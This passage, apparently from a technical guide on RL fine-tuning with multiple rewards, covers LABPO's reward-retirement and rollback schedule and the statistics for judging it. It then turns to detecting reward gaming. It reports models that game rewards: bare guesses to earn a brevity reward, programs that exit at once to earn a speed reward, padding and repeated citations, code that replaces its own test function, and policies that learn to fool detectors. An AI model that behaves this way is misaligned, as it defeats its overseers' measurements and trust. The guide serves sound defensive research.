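Each retirement discards at most 400 steps, so six retirements discard at most 2,400. The longest possible run therefore has 5,400 steps, 1.8 times the 3,000 of ordinary GRPO. It also needs up to 55 evaluations. If one evaluation took as long as 20 training steps, the whole run would take about 2.2 times as long as ordinary GRPO without evaluations.

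Hu and colleagues describe 1.8 as a worst case and note that the figure is lower when the best checkpoint is close to the point of retirement. That is uncommon under their rule, because any rise of at least 0.0005 keeps the reward on for four more evaluations. The best checkpoint is therefore usually exactly 400 steps back, and it can be closer only if the policy later equalled its best score or beat it by less than 0.0005. A run that retires all six rewards will probably discard close to 2,400 steps, although it may discard fewer if it finishes early in the last phase.

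### Habits that survive retirement

Rollback removes only what the policy learned after the best checkpoint, so in the invented trace, any bad behavior learned in the first 200 steps would remain. In the citation-ratio experiment, the model trained on LABPO's schedule still repeated its citations slightly more than the model it started from, which is consistent with this limit.

A model can keep a behaviour after the reward for it is switched off. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools, then trained it on answer accuracy alone. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five tool calls per question, while a model trained only on accuracy made about one. The paper takes this as evidence of a lasting strategy rather than temporary reward hacking. But persistence alone can't establish that a behaviour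 is useful, since OpenAI's models also seem to have kept their goblin metaphors after the company removed the reward that encouraged them.

If a desirable property such as valid JSON persists without its reward, it is safer to switch that reward off early. When the policy may have gamed a property, the designer has to inspect the restored checkpoint and, if necessary, go back to an earlier one than the best score would suggest.

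### How much the schedule contributed

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of LABPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. These are its average scores on ChJGBench:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised start, no reinforcement learning | 0.7667 |
| Primary reward only | 0.7684 |
| Primary reward and all six auxiliary rewards, always on | 0.7671 |
| Retirement without rollback | 0.7718 |
| Retirement with rollback | 0.7786 |

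Leaving all six rewards on gave almost no improvement over the supervised model. The full method beat the primary reward alone by 0.0102, and removing rollback eliminated about two-thirds of that advantage.

This comparison favours LABPO because the run with only the primary reward had far fewer training steps and couldn't roll back to its best checkpoint. A fairer control would train on the primary reward for the same number of steps and allow rollback. An even closer control would run the complete schedule with six dummy rewards that are always zero. If that run also reached 0.7786, the gain would come from rollback and extra training, not from the auxiliary rewards.

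Hu and colleagues don't report repeated runs of these configurations, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much scores vary. To test whether the order of the rewards matters, they ran the method with five orders, starting from the base model without supervised training. The scores ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. The original order scored highest, but by only 0.0012. All five beat the base model's 0.6406.

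If the order had no effect, that standard deviation would measure the variation between runs, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.0027 × √2 = 0.0038. The full method's advantage over the primary reward alone is 2.7 times that, so it probably isn't just luck. Rollback's contribution of 0.0068 is 1.8 times that, which is less convincing. Retirement without rollback beat the primary reward alone by 0.0034, and the primary reward alone beat all rewards together by 0.0013, both less than one standard deviation. Five runs from a weaker starting model are a crude guide, but they suggest that only the largest difference in the table deserves much confidence.

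The order test covers five of the 720 possible orders of these six rewards, and Hu and colleagues caution against applying its results to other rewards. Order probably matters in some cases, because a model has to produce parsable output before a checker can score its content.

LABPO also raised the supervised model's average score from 0.7593 to 0.7893 on LawBench tasks and from 0.777 to 0.826 on LegalBench tasks. These comparisons don't include a model trained on the primary reward alone, so they don't separate the effect of the schedule from that of reinforcement learning in general.

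### A threshold smaller than the noise

Suppose that the development set has 1,000 yes-or-no items. A score of 0.77 then has a standard error of

√(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 1000) = 0.013

which is about 27 times the retirement threshold. One extra correct answer raises the score by 0.001, twice what the rule requires, so a single item can decide whether a reward stays on. Hu and colleagues don't give the size of their development set, and most of their metrics allow partial credit, which usually reduces the noise.

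Comparing two checkpoints on the same items also reduces the standard error of the difference in their accuracy, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If d is the share of the N items that only one checkpoint gets right, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d ÷ N). With 1,000 items, it is 0.007 when d is 5 per cent and 0.003 when d is 1 per cent. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take 200,000 items when d is 5 per cent and 40,000 when d is 1 per cent.

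Using the best score so far makes the rule less sensitive to one bad evaluation but more sensitive to one lucky one. The first auxiliary reward stays on at its first check if any of four new scores clearly beats the starting score. If the policy isn't improving and its scores fluctuate randomly around a constant level by much more than 0.0005, each of the five scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the reward stays on nearly 80 per cent of the time.

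The test is harder for later rewards because LABPO, when it rolls back, reuses the best checkpoint's stored score instead of measuring it again. If that score was the highest of seven, the next reward has only about a 4 in 11 (36 per cent) chance of beating it with four new scores. The rule is therefore too lenient with the first reward and becomes stricter with each later one, whatever their merits. A designer can remove most of this bias by scoring the restored checkpoint again on fresh items, which takes one evaluation per retirement.

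These lucky peaks don't directly inflate the published results, because Hu and colleagues didn't use the test set to choose checkpoints. But the method may still switch off a useful reward too early, or return to a checkpoint that scored well by chance and discard 400 steps of real progress.

### Stalled scores and gamed rewards

LABPO switches rewards when the development score stalls, but a stall can have causes unrelated to the auxiliary reward. The learning rate may have become too low, the remaining questions may be too hard, or the policy may have learned what it can from the primary reward. Hu and colleagues report that the score stalled under the authenticity reward and rose again after the rollback and the switch to the next reward. The authenticity reward may have been holding the policy back, but resuming from an earlier checkpoint on different training examples could also have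 restarted progress.

The opposite error, leaving on an auxiliary reward that the policy is gaming, is more dangerous. The primary reward stays on, so it can raise the development score while the policy games the auxiliary reward. For example, a model could fill its reasoning with repeated citations, and the rule would leave the authenticity reward on as long as the judgments kept improving slightly.

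A designer can measure what an auxiliary reward contributes by training two copies of the same checkpoint for 400 steps, one with the reward and one without, and comparing them on the same development items. Six such controls would take 2,400 extra steps, about as many as LABPO's rollbacks can discard. If the two copies disagree on 5 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.014 or more, even before allowing for variation between training runs. It could catch serious harm, but not gains as small as those in the ablation.

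For a simple format reward, the designer may not need such a comparison, because the format checker already measures compliance. The designer can set the reward's weight to zero once nearly all outputs comply, keep running the checker, and switch the reward back on if compliance falls.

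## Detecting that a reward has been gamed

For most auxiliary rewards other than format, a higher score could reflect a real improvement or a shortcut, so a team needs more evidence to tell which. Logs are the easiest evidence to collect, because a program can record them throughout training. Rewriting outputs and comparing checkpoints take more work, and are most useful before a release or when the logs look suspicious.

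### Logging each reward separately

The total reward can rise while a model gets much worse at its task. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show this with a simplified policy that chooses between two strategies. One tries to solve the problem, and the other goes straight for an auxiliary reward such as brevity. A correct answer and the auxiliary property each earn 1. With one of their settings, the average rewards are:

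| Strategy | Correctness | Auxiliary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Switching to the auxiliary strategy raises the total reward by 0.09 but loses almost nine-tenths of the correct answers. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates lead this policy to the auxiliary strategy from any starting point. Real training runs ended similarly, with models giving bare guesses to earn a brevity reward and writing programs that exited immediately to earn a speed reward.

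A useful log records the average of each reward before weighting, alongside accuracy on held-out questions. It should also include each reward's standard deviation within groups, which affects that reward's effective weight, as well as the answer rate, output length and share of truncated outputs.

The primary score has to count a missing answer as a failure. Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, this reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, even though their model's accuracy collapsed. The wrong answers disappeared along with the right ones, so the two effects on the reward nearly cancelled.

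Accuracy on the training questions can't replace a held-out score. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test. Training accuracy climbed steeply, while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. When there are only a few possible answers, a model can earn reward by guessing, for example by favouring the most common choice in the training set.

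The held-out score also needs a different checker from the reward, not just different questions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which the checker accepted some wrong answers. Averaged over five random seeds, the share of test answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Each run sampled only 320 responses. The starting model already gave many wrong answers that the checker accepted, so training only had to make them more common.

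### Auditing the answer extractor

In many training systems, the same code extracts the final answer for both the reward and the reported accuracy. An error in that code affects both numbers in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal it.

The 0.5-billion-parameter experiment described earlier tested three extractors on the same 500 outputs. A stronger language model identified the real final answer in each output, after agreeing with a person's labels on 48 of 50 examples. By its reading, 140 of the 500 outputs, or 28.0 per cent, were correct. In the table, precision is lower when an extractor marks wrong outputs correct, and recall is lower when it misses correct ones:

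| Where the extractor looks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Right number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

Changing the extractor could therefore quadruple a model's reported accuracy without any training.

The tag extractor can also produce an apparent gain in accuracy. In a run that used it for the reward, accuracy measured with the same extractor rose from 10.0 to 27.0 per cent, but accuracy measured by taking the last number as the answer rose only from 26.5 to 28.2 per cent. The model had mostly learned to use the tags, so the extractor picked up right answers it had previously missed.

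The tag extractor can also hide a gain. In the run that gave credit for the right number anywhere in the output, accuracy rose from 25.8 to 33.5 per cent when the last number was taken as the answer. Few outputs still had proper tags by then, so the tag extractor would have shown a decline, to at most 6.2 per cent.

A team should audit its extractor on both the starting model and the latest checkpoint, because training changes the extractor's errors. For example, a tag extractor misses untagged answers, but this error disappears once every output has tags. If an extractor accepts the right number anywhere in the output, the policy may learn to list more numbers, which lowers the extractor's precision. An extractor whose errors stay the same is more useful for comparing checkpoints than one that starts with a higher F1 score and gets worse.

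### Correlating the proxy with the true score

Sahoo and Shenk propose two statistics that combine the logs. The Goodhart Divergence Metric (GDM) is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a rolling window:

GDM = correlation(proxy, true reward) over the latest 128 rollouts

The correlation is expected to be near 1 for a healthy reward and to drift towards 0 or below for a gamed one. In the reported run it ended at −0.020. This was interpreted as no relationship rather than a negative one, which is right because chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.17 in either direction with 128 independent rollouts.

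A flat true score gives a correlation near zero whatever the cause. The questions may be too hard, the model may be guessing, or the checker may be failing to find the model's answers. With an answer rate of 11 per cent, the legal run has only about 14 rollouts per window whose true reward isn't zero. If there were none, the correlation would be undefined. The correlation stayed around zero throughout training, so it couldn't have shown when the collapse began.

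A harmless auxiliary reward can also have a low correlation with accuracy. Suppose that 98 per cent of outputs have the right tags and half are correct. Even if every badly tagged output is wrong, the correlation is only

(0.50 − 0.98 × 0.50) ÷ (0.14 × 0.50) = 0.14

where 0.14 and 0.50 are the two standard deviations. A value near 1 is therefore the wrong target for most format rewards.

Pooling rollouts from different questions can even reverse the sign. Take two groups of four:

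| Question | Proxy scores | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4, 4, 4, 5 | Yes, yes, yes, no |
| Hard | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No, no, no, no |

The correlation over all eight rollouts is 0.66, because the easy question has higher scores on both measures. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, and on the easy one it would reinforce the only wrong answer. Subtracting each group's mean from both scores before calculating the correlation gives −0.71, which reveals the problem.

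A strong correlation early in training is no guarantee either. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that it covers only the behaviour of the starting policy. A starting model that never cites one statute twenty times provides no evidence about how the proxy scores such an answer. They prove a lower limit on how much the true score improves:

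improvement ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation under the starting policy, g is the gain in the proxy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. Both scores are in standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and g = 1, the divergence must be at least 1. At exactly 1, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.5. The guaranteed improvement falls to zero at a divergence of 1.33, and at 2 the formula allows a loss of 0.37. These are worst-case figures, but they show how quickly a moderate correlation can stop guaranteeing improvement as the policy changes.

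### The Regret Gap

Sahoo and Shenk's other statistic compares the total change in each score:

Regret Gap = (proxy now − proxy at start) − α × (true reward now − true reward at start)

The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. It is the covariance of the two smoothed scores divided by the variance of the smoothed true score, both measured over the first tenth of training. A gap of zero means that the change in true reward accounts for all of the proxy's change. The legal run ended with a gap of 1.097, so its proxy gained about 1.1 units more than that.

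The calculation assumes that the two scores move together during calibration, which is the first tenth of the run. In the legal run, calibration covers the first 47 steps, and held-out accuracy had already fallen by 17 points at step 45. If the true reward falls while the proxy rises during calibration, α is negative, and later losses in true reward make the gap smaller. For example, if the proxy eventually gains 1.5 and the true reward loses 0.4, the gap is 2.3 with α = 2 but only 0.7 with α = −2. If the true reward barely moves during calibration, calculating α means dividing by a number near zero, so α could take almost any value.

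A gap above zero doesn't prove gaming. When the true reward stays flat, the gap equals the proxy's gain, even if that gain is useful. The gap also has no natural threshold, because doubling all the proxy's weights doubles it. Most teams will find separate plots of held-out accuracy and each reward easier to interpret.

### Measures that share nothing with the reward

A diagnostic that counts the same features as the reward will rise with it, whether or not the outputs improve. Sahoo and Shenk found this with their Confidence Theater Score, which was meant to rate how lawyerly an output looks from 0 to 1. The score combines counts of citations, legal terms and words, all of which their reward also counted.

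The score turned out to measure mostly length. It adds 0.40 for each citation and 0.25 for each word before converting the sum to the 0–1 scale, so one citation counts for as much as 1.6 words. Their formula gives these values:

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| 107 words, no citations or jargon | 0.901 |
| 107 words, five citations, no jargon | 0.916 |
| 193 words, no citations or jargon | 0.985 |

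A plain text of 193 words scores as more "lawyerly" than a shorter one with five citations. After training, almost every output was close to the length limit and scored about 0.99, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The score confirmed that the reward had changed the model's style, which the reward log already showed.

A designer can detect gaming better by working out the easiest way to raise the reward and measuring a side effect of it. If the reward is the share of citations that are genuine, a model can raise it by repeating genuine ones, so the designer can count mentions per distinct statute. For a length reward, the designer can measure how often the model answers.

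A second language-model judge may share the first one's biases. If both give higher scores to answers with headings, they will agree with each other and may both be wrong. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Checking answers against a court's ruling or a statute database is safer, as is having a lawyer read a random sample.

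### Changing the form or the content

A more direct test is to edit outputs and score them again. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) use controlled changes to distinguish score increases caused by something exploitable, such as formatting, from those caused by better content. A sound reward should stay about the same when only the form changes and fall when the content gets worse.

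This test can expose a bad reward before any training. The reward in the legal run fails both halves of the test. Changing "Answer: Yes" to "Answer: No" doesn't affect the reward, because the number of words, citations and legal terms stays the same. Adding 67 words of padding to an output of average length raises the reward by 0.3.

After training, the same method can estimate how much of a gain comes from presentation. Suppose a judge's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.85 during training. The team then strips the headings, bold text and repeated citations from the outputs produced before and after training, and the averages become 0.58 and 0.63. The gain shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, so presentation accounts for about four-fifths of it. The comparison needs only a script and a second round of scoring.

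The opposite edit keeps the presentation but damages the substance. A tester could replace the correct charge with another, swap the relevant statutes for real but unrelated ones, or reverse the conclusion. A tone reward may reasonably stay the same after any of these changes, since it should measure only tone, but a reward for legal support should fall.

Every edit needs checking, because a language model asked to change only the formatting may also correct a mistake. Scripts that delete headings or duplicates are more reliable than having a model rewrite the text. When an edit does require a model, a reviewer can compare a sample of the originals and rewrites without knowing their scores.

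Changing the question can reveal another shortcut, which is taking the answer from the prompt instead of solving the problem. Wang and colleagues put the correct answers to maths problems into the prompts, disguised as problem numbers, and then replaced them with wrong answers. They counted a response as reward hacking if it was right with the true number and wrong with the false one. The reasoning often looked plausible and didn't mention the number, so reading it would often have missed the shortcut. A legal prompt could leak its answer similarly, for example if a case summary mentions the outcome of an appeal.

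### Testing whether a drop is real

When the held-out score falls, the next step is to check whether chance could explain the drop. McNemar's test does this for a paired comparison, in which both checkpoints answer the same questions. It uses only the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other doesn't.

In the legal run, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. If training had no effect, each of these 145 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

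p = 2 × (number of ways to get 0 to 4 heads in 145 tosses) ÷ 2¹⁴⁵
= 2 × 18,174,446 ÷ 2¹⁴⁵
≈ 8.2 × 10⁻³⁷

which is the value that Sahoo and Shenk report. Questions from the same task aren't fully independent, so a more cautious test treats each task as one observation. Accuracy fell on all 16, and the chance of 16 tasks all moving in the same direction is 2 ÷ 2¹⁶, or 0.00003.

Earlier in the run the evidence was much weaker. On the 84 questions used during training, the number of right answers fell from 42 at step 15 to 37 at step 30. That drop could not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because even if the model lost five right answers and gained none, p would be 2 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.06. By step 45 the number had fallen to 28, and the drop from step 15 would be significant unless more than about half of the 84 answers had switched between right and wrong.

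A team can calculate in advance how many questions it needs. With d again as the share of questions that only one checkpoint gets right, and δ as the drop to detect, the number is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ δ² = 7.84 × d ÷ δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of that size. For a drop of two points, δ is 0.02:

| Answers that change | Questions needed |
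|---|---|
| 5% | 980 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 20% | 3,920 |

Leaving out the 0.84 is a common mistake. With 980 questions and 5 per cent of answers changing, a drop of 1.4 points is just significant, but the test would detect a true drop of that size only about half the time. Testing the two checkpoints on different questions requires far more questions, about 6,900 for each checkpoint at an accuracy of 77 per cent. With Sahoo and Shenk's 320 paired questions and 10 per cent of answers changing, a team could expect to detect a drop of no less than about five points.

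To estimate d, a team can evaluate one checkpoint twice. Any differences between the two results come from random sampling of the answers. Averaging several samples per question reduces this noise, but the team then needs a paired test on the averages instead of McNemar's test.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. With 30 independent evaluations of a model that isn't changing, the chance that at least one shows a change significant at p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Requiring p to be below 0.05 ÷ 30 = 0.0017 lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but roughly doubles the number of questions needed to detect a real change. Another option, which uses fewer questions overall, is to follow up a suspicious result by testing the same checkpoint once on a larger set of fresh questions.

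A significant drop shows that one checkpoint is worse than another, but the drop might not recur in another training run. It could also come from a real trade-off rather than reward gaming.

### Finding the gamed rollouts

Once a team knows that a policy is gaming a reward, it can penalise the gamed rollouts or filter them out of training. Both require a detector that can classify individual rollouts.

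*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary language models detect reward gaming without special training. Some examples involved style gaming, such as filling a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score counts positive words. Four of the models classified these examples correctly 91 to 95 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Nano was correct 66 per cent of the time. Across all types of example, GPT-5 Nano also flagged 35 per cent of clean outputs. The detectors could consider the scoring rule only if the text mentioned it, so a team should probably include its own rule in the detector's instructions.

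Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rollouts are gamed, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 3.5 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 9 gamed rollouts and about 35 clean ones. That is acceptable if a person will review the flagged rollouts, but penalising them all would mostly penalise clean ones.

To detect hacking, Wang and colleagues calculate how the model's parameters would change if it were trained to imitate each response, and compress each result into a short list of numbers. They use these numbers to sort the responses into two clusters, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacking. On the law school questions, this method achieved an F1 score of about 80 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for a language model that read the reasoning. GPT-5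 supplied the reference labels, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-5. The method worked less well when more than 90 per cent of responses were hacking, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

### Penalising or filtering

One experiment compared penalties with filtering. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems could replace the function that tested its code. Without either countermeasure, it passed the test by cheating on about 79 per cent of evaluation problems. With a perfect detector, a penalty reduced this to about zero and filtering to 0.9 per cent.

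Penalties also worked better than filtering when the detector was imperfect. A detector that used the model's internal activations was only 80 per cent accurate during training, yet penalties based on it prevented cheating in all three runs. With the same detector used as a filter, the model learned to cheat in one run. Penalties based on a language-model judge that was right only about half the time still gave some protection, but filtering with that judge failed in two of three runs.

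Penalties do more damage than filters when the detector wrongly flags an honest answer. GRPO applies the penalty to every token of the answer, whereas a filter only discards the answer. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with filters solved about two percentage points more problems. But when filters remove more than half of a batch, the few gamed rollouts they miss have a much larger influence on the update.

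A penalty also has to be large enough to allow for missed cases. In that experiment, passing the tests earned 3, correct code formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the detector catches 90 per cent of cheats, the expected reward for cheating is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earns only 0.5, so cheating still earns more reward on average. To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed 3.33, which is the gain from cheating (3) divided by the detection rate (0.9). In one run with a detector of this accuracy, the model learned to cheat despite the penalty.

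Under GRPO, penalizing gamed rollouts stops working if every rollout in a group is gamed, because they all lose the same amount of reward. Filtering them out also fails, since it leaves no rollouts to learn from. Both methods therefore work best while the policy still produces some rollouts that don't game the reward.

A detector that affects training becomes a proxy that the policy can learn to fool. In the programming experiment, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points over the runs in which the policy learned to cheat. In one of these runs, responses grew much longer, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long responses.

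In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), the rewards included signals from detectors that read the model's internal activations, and reward hacking stayed low in all three runs with each detector. After training, the detectors still flagged nearly all the hacking examples in a fixed set of 553 labelled responses, with few false alarms. But the texts in that set didn't change during training, so the test doesn't show that the detectors would recognise a new kind of hack. A team that trains against one detector should keep another solely for evaluation.

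Filtering is simpler for supervised training. Wang and colleagues used their detector to choose examples for rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own answers that passed the checker. This reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. It would also suit a team that reuses rollouts as training data, as OpenAI did when its models' goblin metaphors spread.

### Redesigning and rolling back

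If most of the policy's gain comes from a shortcut, changing the reward is usually better than trying to detect each instance. For example, if a citation reward counts each statute only once, the policy gains nothing by repeating a citation, so repeats don't need to be detected.

Li and colleagues provide evidence for making the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths with a brevity reward and measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct. When they added the two rewards together, the rate was 22.0 per cent. When they gave the brevity reward only for correct answers, it was 58.1 per cent, and responses were still 44 per cent shorter than when they rewarded correctness alone. Lowering the weight of the brevity reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for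 another.

Their method also chooses which reward to treat as primary. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the assumption that an exploitable reward quickly pulls the policy towards a shortcut. This picked correctness in every setting they tried, but it could wrongly pick a format reward if the model already follows that format, since training on it would hardly change the policy. A designer who knows which reward is primary can skip this step.

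Learned habits can persist after the reward is redesigned, so the team often has to roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint too. It should choose the checkpoint by a measure that the old reward didn't influence, such as the answer rate or the number of repeated citations. It also needs to have saved checkpoints early enough in training. The legal model got worse so early that a team saving a checkpoint only every 100 steps would have had to return to the starting model.
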